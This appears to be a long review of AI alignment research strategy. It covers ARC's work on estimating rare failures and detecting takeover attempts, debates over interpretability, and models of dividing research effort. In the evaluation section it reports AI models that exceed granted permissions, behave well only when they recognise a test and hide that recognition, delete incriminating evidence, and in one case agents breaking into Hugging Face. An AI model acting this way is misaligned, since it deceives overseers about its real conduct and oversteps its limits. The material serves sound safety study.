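Soares asks how each plan would survive such a change. One plan is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people can ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares says nobody knows how to keep a very capable system directed at any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamonds, and that truth is much harder to define than diamond. Another plan is to train a second network to report what the first one knows. He expects this to fail when the first network develops concepts that are new to the second. He wants people to put more effort into interpretability, but thinks it would solve the hard part only if the tools still worked on a system after the turn, the system's design let people direct it, and people understood it well enough to do so.

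John Wentworth, an independent researcher, is looking for a form that the concepts of any intelligent system should share. Finding it might let people locate a concept inside an alien mind. Soares doubts that Wentworth is right, but he welcomes the research because it would help with the hard part if it succeeded.

This question is useful to ask of any theory of change, though the answers depend on whether the turn will happen. Soares has his imagined versions of Ngo and Shah object that he is overconfident, since natural selection never tried to keep humans aligned with its "goal", whereas engineers would try to keep AI aligned with theirs. The theorist Paul Christiano thinks AI could become uncontrollable without any such turn. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he writes that nothing conceptually surprising has to happen for models to go from hacking another company for a better score to trying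 to take over a government. The same kind of behaviour only has to appear in more capable models. If he is right, researchers can already study the hard part in present systems, although their present methods may fail to solve it.

Wentworth's own criticism is about incentives. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) retells the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment would acquire a paradigm and then advance faster, but he had given up that hope by the end of 2024. In his account, researchers who turn to a hard problem see nowhere to start and go back to an easier one within seconds, so work on easy problems has spread through the field at the expense of the rest.

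In an earlier essay, *The Plan*, Wentworth explained why he would accept slow progress. He thought researchers were so confused about what an agent is that even a partial gain in understanding would be worth far more than extra effort on anything else. He would have changed his strategy only if about 18 to 24 months remained.

Some readers doubted that researchers avoid hard problems, since people in the field admire anyone who finds a new one. Another reader compared Wentworth to the older language researchers who dismissed neural networks because the networks lacked some true essence of language. The drunk in the streetlight joke also knows that he lost his keys in the park, whereas nobody knows where the solution to alignment is. It is therefore sensible to start where one can see, as long as somebody notices when the lit area has been searched.

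### Gao's defence of ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, thinks researchers can pursue full understanding of neural networks as a long-term goal and still get regular feedback. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) compares two ways of finding a fault in a program: printing a few values at a time and guessing what is wrong, or using a debugger to look inside. A programmer who uses a debugger often discovers assumptions she didn't know she had made. Gao expects understanding a network to help researchers in the same way, especially when a scheming model and an honest one behave alike. He adds that people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

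Gao proposes two kinds of measurement. Researchers can test the description of a feature by replacing the feature's actual activity with activity predicted from the description, as Goodfire's researchers later did with neurons. Researchers can test a circuit, a small set of components that supposedly produces some behaviour, by disabling everything else and checking that the behaviour remains. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so Gao wants researchers to use weaker versions and tighten them as methods improve.

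As evidence of progress, Gao compares his team's results with earlier work. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a small language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 channels, and it left out a whole class of other components. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. But the team trained new models that were easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing one. Gao guesses that the technique can be extended to existing models.

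One critic replied that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that even an answer to a single question is unreliable because some structure elsewhere in the network might prove it wrong. If Gao would settle for less than full understanding, the critic did not see how his programme differed from the pragmatic one. Gao writes that full understanding might be impossible. A supporter argued that the two programmes differ when developers train a model against a warning signal. The model may learn to hide whatever sets off the signal, and people who understand the mechanism would be better able to correct the cause.

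### Christiano's search for failure stories

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded after leading alignment research at OpenAI, would avoid the critic's first difficulty by having an algorithm read the explanation, so people would not need to understand it. ARC is a good test of the case for deep understanding because its work is mostly mathematical, its plan is unusually explicit, and one of its former researchers has published detailed objections.

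Christiano developed a way to make theoretical progress before there is anything to test. He proposes an algorithm for producing an aligned system, then tries to tell a plausible story in which people use it and still get a dangerous system. If the story is concrete and he can't rule it out, even if it is unlikely, he changes or drops the algorithm and starts again.

Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its owners can see the diamond only through a camera. To find out what the AI knows, they train an extra part of the network, a reporter, to answer questions about the diamond. They reward it when its answers match those of people who have studied the footage. But the reporter might learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage, which gives the right answer in every training example. If someone later put a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the reporter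 would answer that the diamond is safe, even if the AI knew it was gone.

A story like this takes almost no effort to produce, anyone can check whether it makes sense, and the next proposer can see from it what to fix. However, an algorithm may survive only because nobody has thought of the right story. Christiano has acknowledged a related weakness in an exchange with Soares: if nobody could turn a good argument that a plan will fail into a concrete story, the method would miss that argument.

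*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) objects to the whole approach, arguing that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, intuition and crude tricks, so progress in alignment probably will too. This fairly describes how people made networks more capable, but they could check whether a trick had worked by running the network. ARC is interested in failures that running the network does not reveal.

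### Why sampling misses rare failures

A tester has to try a billion random inputs to expect one example of a one-in-a-billion failure, and she still has a 37% chance of seeing none. To estimate the failure rate to within about 10%, she needs around a hundred failures, which would take a hundred billion inputs. A model with this fault that answered a billion requests a day would fail about once a day.

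The rate of bad behavior can also change after the test. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. Bad behavior that almost never happens during testing would then happen all the time.

Understanding the model's structure could make so many samples unnecessary. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and the model's structure shows that they are independent. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻¹⁸. Observing one directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probabilities of the three conditions separately.

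That estimate assumes the three conditions are independent. If the model has a hidden plan that makes them all true together, the chance of catastrophe could be one in a million, a trillion times higher than if they were independent. So an explanation has to account for how the parts work together. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the aim as breaking a frightening object into pieces that can't conspire against you. A single neuron cannot deceive anyone, so checking neurons one at a time would not show that a network is honest.

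### The Matching Sampling Principle

ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle. Take a network *M* with parameters θ that receives two random inputs, a context *c* and a further input *x*. For a given context, let μ(*c*) be the network's true average output over all *x*, and *v*(*c*) the variance of that output. For every architecture *M*, the principle says, there is an estimator *G* such that for every θ there is an explanation π, no longer than a fixed multiple of θ, with which *G* meets three conditions for every tolerance ε greater than zero:

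1. *G* takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times.
2. Averaged over random contexts, (*G* − μ(*c*))² is at most ε² times the average of *v*(*c*).
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The first two conditions describe what sampling achieves. If ε is 0.01, *G* has about the time needed for 10,000 runs. If the output is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the variance is 0.25 and the squared error may average at most 0.000025, a typical error of half a percentage point. Averaging 10,000 random runs would do equally well. The context prevents cheating. If *G* had to estimate only one number, the explanation could state that number, but it is too short to list the answers for every context.

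ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, *G* must deduce its answer from the network's structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble those it has tried. Suppose a rough analysis of a network predicts an average output of 0, and *G* then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 each time. A sampler would return 1, but *G* should return 100/2ⁿ because it has found no reason for the other inputs to behave the same way.

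Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits seems likely to output 1 on half its inputs, but the true figure is 49%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the explanation shows that only the first ten bits matter, *G* can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and get the exact answer.

Even if the principle is true, it doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of rare failures. For a one-in-a-billion failure with ε at 0.01, the second condition allows a typical error about 300 times larger than the chance of failure, so an estimator that always answered zero would pass. ARC is relying on the further hope that an estimator that never does worse than sampling on any network should do far better on trained networks, because they contain so much structure to exploit.

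The principle is also limited to the claim that a good explanation exists. ARC therefore has a second version, called "train and explain", in which an algorithm tracks the network's training and builds the explanation as the structure forms. The algorithm may take at most a fixed multiple of the training time. If it took as long as training, it would double the cost of producing the model, which ARC considers a small expense for avoiding a catastrophe.

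### From the principle to an aligned model

Winer describes how ARC hopes to use this. While a model trains, a program would detect structure as it appears in the weights and turn it into advice for the estimator. The estimator would combine the advice with a description of the inputs the model will receive, and calculate the chance of a catastrophic failure. Developers would then train the model to lower that figure.

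This requires estimators for many kinds of network, tools for finding structure during training, and a way to describe real inputs, such as the questions people ask a chatbot. It also requires a mathematical definition of good behaviour. Winer also lists an optional method for telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons.

Nearly all of ARC's published progress is on the first requirement. By late 2025 it had an estimator that competes with sampling at estimating how likely a random vector is to point within 90 degrees of every direction in a random set. The estimator takes in one direction at a time and keeps a simplified formula for the result so far. Versions of it can estimate how often a random logical formula is true, and the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of a random matrix of 1s and −1s.

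ARC then turned to random multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Some averages in such a network can be calculated without sampling. If the input to a neuron follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the neuron replaces negative values with zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Neurons in later layers have correlated inputs, so the estimator also tracks variances and correlations among several neurons from layer to layer. In June 2026 Winer called the resulting algorithm one of the crown jewels of the approach. For very wide networks, it is more efficient than sampling when averaged over random weights.

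But ARC needs to explain learned structure, and random weights contain none. By late 2025, ARC had made substantial but incomplete progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer and only its final set of weights trained. It had no solution for random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights and can therefore perform much more complicated computations. After returning to ARC as executive director in mid-2026, Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks, referring to AlgZoo, a collection of tiny models that ARC uses as test cases. One of these models has only 432 parameters.

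### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed in its main plan. ARC supported him in writing up his reasons. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025), he puts the chance that the plan will work at about 0%, and says his colleagues usually put it at 10–20%. He compares the work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with some people laying bricks in Liverpool while others lay the road in New York.

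Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the model. GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and studying the network will not reveal a deeper reason. ARC has to accept some such facts as given. But if it may also accept "the model behaves nicely when asked" as given, it has explained nothing that matters for safety. Matolcsi did not see how to separate the facts ARC may accept from those it must explain.

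He also doubted that ARC could direct its effort to the right facts. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but doesn't know that gravity causes both. A program that looks for the best explanation might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the network that plans to deceive people.

Hilton replied that he would be satisfied with a less ambitious goal, a formal framework that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. At first he thought ARC might postpone the question of unexplained facts, but after further discussion he agreed that no realistic application could avoid it, because realistic models learn from real data.

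ARC gave a fuller answer in 2026, evidently from Christiano after his return. In 2025 it was willing to accept some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. It now holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation, and that an estimator should be able to work out how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen more efficiently than by playing the games. ARC would take only facts about the outside world as given, and it prefers simpler ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "This model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a method that looks for simple facts should not adopt it.

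The answer to the second objection is that ARC no longer tries to explain selected behaviours. It wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers all the structure the model has learned. The estimator can work out unimportant details when someone asks about them. A version of the problem remains because ARC must still decide which facts about the world to include. It hopes to include roughly those the model has learned.

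These answers make the plan clearer, but ARC admits they don't make it look any easier. Their main merit is that if ARC fails to explain a network that plays chess or sorts numbers, it can no longer say that some of the facts involved were inexplicable.

Christiano also says the answers from such a system would be limited. It would never report that a model is trying to take over. Its users would have to ask about something measurable, such as the probability that investigating some incident would uncover something horrible. That probability should jump when the model begins a takeover attempt. This method would miss a takeover hidden so well that the investigation would find nothing.

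### What an outsider could check

The working estimators from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) are the easiest of its results to check. Anyone can generate new random networks, give the estimator and a sampler the same computing time, and compare their errors. ARC has turned this comparison into a public contest with the competition platform AIcrowd, inviting people to improve on its algorithms. But beating a sampler on random networks is only weak evidence that an estimator would do the same on trained ones.

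Another difficulty is that ARC has not defined "mechanistic". Ordinary sampling already meets the first two conditions of the Matching Sampling Principle, so only the third, that the method be mechanistic, can exclude it. One reader of *Returning to ARC* reported that his tool had fully explained the 432-parameter model. The tool calculated an accuracy of 0.953019, and sampling gave the same figure. A sampled figure normally differs by chance from the true one in the later digits, and reliable agreement to six places would take more than a hundred billion samples. More likely, both figures came from the same samples, in which case the tool had described those samples without predicting anything about other inputs.

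A better test would use a network with a planted failure. A researcher could train a small network to fail only when 30 particular input bits are all 1, which happens about once in a billion random inputs. She would then give ARC's estimator the weights and training records of this network and of similar networks without the fault. Testing each network on a million random inputs would almost always find no failures. If the estimator identified the faulty network and came close to its true failure rate, it would have done what ARC wants it to do, whether or not anyone could define "mechanistic".

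Theorems can also be checked, increasingly by computer now that AI systems write formal proofs of hard results. A proof can establish that an estimator works on a stated class of networks, but a reader still has to judge whether that class resembles any network a company would release.

ARC's broadest conjectures are much harder to refute. ARC believes that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the fact itself. Matolcsi mentions the Hadamard conjecture, a statement about tables of 1s and −1s that mathematicians overwhelmingly expect to be true. ARC looked for a simple reason why it should be true and found none. But ARC can still say that the Hadamard conjecture is false or that the reason hasn't been found yet, and nobody can check every possible explanation to prove otherwise.

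Sharper problems are the most ambiguous sign. The Alignment Research Center's earlier post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divided the plan into three challenges and predicted significant progress on two of them within six months. One of the two was to define formally what counts as an explanation. In 2025 Matolcsi wrote that ARC had not got very far with a formal language for explanations and had given that project lower priority. The Matching Sampling Principle is a much more exact target, and ARC has since reached several of the smaller goals it derived from the principle. Lakatos would count that in ARC's favour. But a group that chooses its own problems can always find some it can solve, so an outsider should give more weight to a problem that a critic has chosen.

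Matolcsi wrote that he would be "extremely impressed and surprised" if a single method explained several networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, and that this would give him hope for more realistic cases. Christiano says that explaining the AlgZoo models, small networks of this kind, would be a huge milestone. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also expects that, if the agenda is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months, or by about the summer of 2027.

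## The view that the field should divide its effort among agendas

A researcher who accepts Christiano's low estimate of ARC's chances can sensibly work on something else and still be glad that ARC exists, but if everyone worked on something else, ARC would have no staff. The best choice for one researcher can differ from the best distribution of researchers across a field. Some philosophers of science have built simple mathematical models of this difference.

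Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a morning in 1787 when the evidence favours the phlogiston theory over Lavoisier's chemistry by 51% to 49%. At noon Lavoisier performs an experiment that reverses the figures. If every chemist follows the better-supported theory, the whole profession switches to Lavoisier's as soon as the news arrives. Each chemist has behaved reasonably, but Kitcher thinks such a community is badly run and would prefer a few stubborn people to keep working on the less-supported theory. Geology, for example, was better off because Alexander du Toit and a few others kept developing Wegener's theory of continental drift when most geologists had dismissed it.

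Laudan's distinction between acceptance and pursuit allows everyone to believe the better theory while some people work on the other. Kitcher replies that this doesn't solve the problem, because someone who only wants true beliefs for herself has no reason to work on a theory she thinks is probably false. She has a reason once she wants the whole community to find the truth and considers what her colleagues are doing. Kitcher's claim is a little too strict, because a long shot like agenda B in the earlier example can be worth one person's time if success would be valuable enough. But the number of people already working on an agenda clearly matters, and the criteria for judging promise mostly leave it out.

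### How many people the weaker method should get

In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that crystallography is more likely to work, so they all use it, and they still haven't found the structure.

Suppose there are 100 researchers and two rival methods, of which at most one can succeed. If *n* people work on a method, its chance of success is *p*(1 − e^(−0.05*n*)), where *p* is the chance it would have with unlimited labour. *p* is 0.6 for the better method and 0.3 for the weaker one. The part in brackets is the share of *p* that *n* people achieve. It is about 39% for 10 people and 92% for 50, so the first people to join a method add much more than later ones.

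If all 100 join the better method, the field succeeds about 60% of the time. The hundredth person adds only about 0.02 percentage points. If she moved to the other method, where nobody is working, she would add about 1.5 points, some 70 times as much, even though that method is only half as promising. It pays to keep moving people until one more would add the same amount on either side. Kitcher's formula for that point is

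*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) ÷ 2*k*

where *N* is the number of researchers, *k* is how quickly the methods respond to extra people (0.05 here), and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two chances with unlimited labour. This gives (5 + 0.69) ÷ 0.1, or 57 people on the better method and 43 on the weaker one. The field then succeeds about 83% of the time.

How to divide researchers among agendas depends on the size of the field. If there are only 10 researchers, all of them should work on the better method. Someone should start on the weaker one only when the field has about 15.

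To simplify the algebra, Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed. He reports that similar conclusions hold without this assumption. However, the gain from dividing effort is then smaller. If the two methods succeeded or failed independently, the best split would be about 63 to 37 and would give about a 68% chance of success.

His other assumption, that people can recognise a correct answer, as chemists usually can with a proposed structure, is harder to carry over to alignment. A bad method for controlling a superhuman system might look just like a good one. Dividing the effort would not help developers who could not tell which method had worked. If they simply used the one they had always preferred, the 57–43 split would give them a 57% chance of success, slightly worse than putting everyone on that method.

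### Credit for being first

Kitcher next imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so a researcher may prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors. In the example with 100 researchers, people would stop switching when 72 were using the more promising method and 28 the other, and the field would succeed about 81% of the time. These selfish chemists succeed far more often as a group than the high-minded ones, who all chose the more promising method.

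Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), applies this kind of reasoning to how scientists give credit for discoveries. The first team to make a discovery gets the credit, and a team that finishes a week later gets almost nothing. Strevens explains this rule as a way to distribute effort among research programmes so that society benefits as much as possible. A second discovery of the same thing is usually worth little to society, so rewarding only the first roughly matches the reward to the benefit. Scientists then weigh a programme's chance of success against the credit they could expect from joining it, so they don't all choose the programme most likely to succeed.

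The rule fits alignment less well. Whoever solved the problem for superhuman systems would presumably get plenty of credit, but a researcher's next job depends on what she can show now. Credit for results on today's models draws people to agendas that produce such results quickly, regardless of their chance of solving the larger problem. A second partial safeguard can also be worth developing after the first, because two may protect people better than one.

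Many alignment researchers already care about the common goal and could choose the agenda where they would add most, provided they know what everyone else is working on. They also depend on other people's decisions. Viola (2015) points out in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* that institutions inside and outside science, as well as the choices of individual scientists, shape how scientific labour is divided. In alignment, fellowship programmes and funders could reserve places for neglected agendas rather than relying on prizes to attract researchers.

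### When everyone hears the same bad news

Even a well-divided field may not stay divided, because researchers learn from one another. They have to balance exploitation (using the option that looks best so far) against exploration (trying other options to learn how good they are). Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, describes exploration as a kind of public good, because the person who tries a probably inferior option risks a worse result, while everyone gets the information. People left to themselves may therefore explore too little.

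The philosopher Kevin Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) gives an example of four medical researchers comparing a new treatment with a familiar one. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. The new treatment is better, but both get mildly discouraging results, which happens 16% of the time. When all four share their results, even the most optimistic researcher's estimate falls to 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and nobody discovers the mistake, because using the old treatment provides no information about the new one. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%, and she would have continued.

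Zollman then simulated larger groups. In some, everyone saw everyone's results. In others, people were arranged in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results. The rings settled on the better treatment more often, but took much longer. Unlucky results spread slowly around the ring, so somebody usually kept testing the better treatment until the evidence improved.

This result supports telling colleagues less only in a narrow range of cases. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with other settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%. Large groups also gained little from sharing less.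 With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group chose correctly 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds instead of 20.

Sharing less therefore helps when the problem is hard because the options are close in quality, there are few researchers, and each batch of data is small. Alignment may well be such a problem, although Rosenstock and colleagues warn that nobody knows which real communities these models describe. They also suggest better remedies than sharing less. Some researchers can keep testing an option that looks worse, and a field can require a certain amount of data before it abandons anything. In a related model, full sharing worked better than the ring when, 35% of the time, each researcher tried the option she thought worse.

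Philosophers often use the history of stomach ulcers, which are mostly caused by a bacterium, to illustrate the danger of sharing results. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand people, and his report supposedly ended research on the bacterial hypothesis for decades. His method was unsuited to detecting this kind of bacterium. But when Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann studied the literature of the preceding decade for *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), they found that researchers had largely abandoned the hypothesis before he published. Earlier work had blamed the wrong bacteria, and the theory that acid caused ulcers had led to treatments that seemed to work. The case is therefore poor evidence against sharing results, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that history offers many better examples.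 It does show how a field can keep pursuing an approach that produces useful results while leaving the main cause unstudied.

Interpretability may have had a similar episode. If Cammarata is right that he misread his early evidence of tangled neurons, more researchers should have kept studying single neurons. They could have known about his work and still tested its conclusion with better tools. But stubborn researchers can also hold out too long. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) notes that the mechanisms that keep a field diverse can also delay agreement on a successful theory.

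### Where the next researcher should go

Applying this view requires a count of the people already working on each agenda. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worked on the kind of practical interpretability the DeepMind team recommends. The same review estimates 50 to 100 for sparse autoencoders and related methods, so this one family of methods may have had more people than the whole practical approach.

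These figures are rough, and the categories overlap. The practical entry lists Lee Sharkey, who is better known for trying to take networks apart completely, and a study of hidden goals that made some use of sparse autoencoders. The figures also do not measure spending, and a company team that experiments on the largest models can use far more computing power per person than a group that proves theorems.

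Nanda's team thinks the next researcher who has to choose an agenda should probably move towards practical work. The team expects curiosity-driven basic science to attract more people than its value justifies, because many researchers enjoy it most. Its members disagree about how much of the field should still do such science, and they find it hard to tell whether full reverse engineering has too many researchers.

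Wentworth makes nearly the opposite claim, that researchers drift towards problems where progress is easy. Both claims could be true, because Nanda's team is thinking mainly of interpretability and Wentworth of alignment as a whole. Interpretability could have too many people exploring without a test while the field has too few working on its hardest problems. But both claims rest on impressions of what researchers like to do, and the available counts are too crude to confirm either.

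Advice that is right for the next researcher can be wrong if many people follow it. Suppose the earlier example starts with 90 people on the better method and 10 on the weaker one, which gives the field a 71% chance of success. Advising the next person to switch to the weaker method is right until 33 people have moved, which raises the chance to 83%. If all 90 move, the chance falls to 30%.

The DeepMind team's advice was plausible for interpretability researchers in December 2025. It is weaker a year later, now that Anthropic's team has moved in the same direction and the work on single neurons has given ambitious researchers a new method to try. The DeepMind team hopes practical work will eventually no longer be neglected, so it presumably expects its advice to stop applying. Someone choosing now should consider who has changed agendas since then and how many people already work on the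 agenda she has in mind.

### Which agendas to include

Kitcher's formula divides researchers between two methods that somebody has already judged worth considering. With 100 researchers, it would assign someone to the second method even if that method's chance of success with unlimited labour were only about 0.4%. Hardly anyone can tell such a chance from zero, and there are far more than two candidate methods. A funder who supported every idea that might conceivably work would soon run out of researchers, so a portfolio still needs a criterion for which ideas to include.

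However, the test need not rank the agendas, since several can deserve some researchers' effort at once, as Šešelja and Straßer observe of theories. Misjudging the promise of an agenda that passes may also do little harm. Suppose the weaker method's chance of success with unlimited labour is really 10%, not 30%. The 57–43 split then gives a 65.4% chance of success overall, while the best possible split gives 66.0%. Reviewers would therefore do better to spend their time keeping out hopeless agendas than arguing about the exact merits of those they admit.

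### Agendas that fail together

Dividing effort among agendas protects a field only if the agendas can fail for different reasons. Suppose both methods in the example work only if dangerous systems resemble today's language models, and there is a 70% chance that they will. The best split then has a 58% chance of success. Adding more agendas that depend on the same assumption could never raise that chance above 70%.

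Suppose a third method can work only if the assumption is false, and would then succeed just 20% of the time even with unlimited labour. Moving 10 of the 100 researchers to it lowers the field's chance of success through the other two methods by about 1.4 percentage points, but adds about 2.4 through the third. The field's overall chance rises to 59%, so the move is worth making even though those ten researchers will almost certainly fail.

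Much of alignment research depends on future AI resembling language models. The DeepMind team concedes that anyone who expects future AI to be very different should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety work, including its own. Practical interpretability, sparse autoencoders and the supervision of strong models by weak ones could all fail if that expectation is right. Agent foundations depends much less on what future systems look like, which is a reason to keep some people working on it even if each of them is more likely to fail. A funder comparing agendas should therefore list the assumptions behind each one as well as its chance of success.

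### Teams that are too small

The argument so far assumes that the first few people to work on a method add the most to its chance of success. Kitcher also considers methods whose chance of success rises slowly with the first few people, then faster, and finally levels off. If an agenda needs 40 people to reach its full chance of success, his formula for this case gives it half of that chance with 20 people, but less than 3% of it with four.

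Spreading people thinly can then be a serious mistake. For example, if 40 researchers working together would have a 6% chance of success on any one of ten such agendas, splitting them into ten teams of four would give them a combined chance of about 1.7%.

In this case individual researchers can't fix a bad distribution of effort either, because one person who moves from a crowded method to an empty one achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's solution is for the head of a laboratory to move a whole group at once. Companies and large funders can do this in alignment, but they can also empty an agenda just as quickly.

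It is unclear which pattern fits which agenda. A theorist may do her best work alone, but work that needs new tools and large experiments probably requires a team from the start. If ten agendas each need a team and a funder has money for 40 people, the funder should probably choose one or two of the agendas, even if all ten deserve somebody's effort.

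## Do current tests measure what the agendas are for?

A funder who divides researchers among several agendas will want to know after a year or two which agendas are working. Most of the evidence will come from tests on existing models, but many current tests cannot show which agenda is better.

### The model may recognise the test

In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 100 invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for example by giving it a chance to destroy evidence against itself. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of them. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in more than 80% of them it said that it seemed to be taking a test.

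Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers checked whether the model would have behaved just as well if it hadn't noticed it was being tested. They found fourteen directions in its internal activity that seemed related to awareness of testing. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four were differences in the model's activity between contrasting prompts, such as a sentence calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers then suppressed one direction at a time and ran the 100 situations again.

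Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention testing less often. Suppressing some of them also made it start to misbehave, usually in 5% of situations or fewer and at most in 8–9%. Suppressing ten randomly chosen features produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model was not enough to cause it. In one situation, Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete incriminating files, without mentioning a test. With one direction suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files.

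The 8% is not the model's true rate of misbehaviour, because it is the highest of fourteen results and a model may reason less well than usual when part of its activity is suppressed. Some of the suppressed directions may also have represented ethics as well as testing, which Anthropic thought unlikely but could not rule out. In a test of whether the model would sabotage research, suppression raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In a test involving financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it noticed tests and partly because it had really improved. That seems fair, but nobody could have told from the original 0% how much each contributed.

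The same effect could reverse a comparison between agendas. Suppose one training method produces a model that recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.2 × 10%, or 2%. Another method produces a model that recognises 98% of tests and misbehaves in 30% of the situations it takes to be real, so its measured rate is 0.02 × 30%, or 0.6%. The second model would have the lower rate in tests but misbehave three times as often in use.

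Anthropic has repeated the suppression on later models. In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Claude Mythos Preview, from April, showed a similar pattern. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did normally, as hugobowne notes in *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the results. Suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in any earlier Claude model.

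Models still recognize when they are being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognized tests at significant rates and did not always say so. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critical reading on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate the problem. It also points out that most of the AI graders come from the same family as the model they grade, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

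After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while the later GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, did so 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. In its own tests, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found signs that Astra suspected it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reported. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment", as quoted by the news outlet Transformer. OpenAI also accepts in its system card that such awareness limits what its alignment tests can show.

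Evaluators can at least measure whether a model can recognise a test, as well as how it behaves in one. For their *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and checked for sabotage. They also tested whether each model could tell such simulations from real use. A low rate of sabotage is stronger evidence of how a model will behave in real use if the model can't tell the difference.

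### The score may rise with general ability

A safety score can also improve because models are becoming more capable overall. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happened with the models of the time. They collected the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. They put the results on a common scale and combined them into one weighted sum, choosing the weights that spread the models out as widely as possible. This sum accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results.

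They then ranked the models by general ability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, −100% the reverse order, and 0% no relation. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in scalable oversight | 88.8% |
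| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science; used in scalable oversight | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
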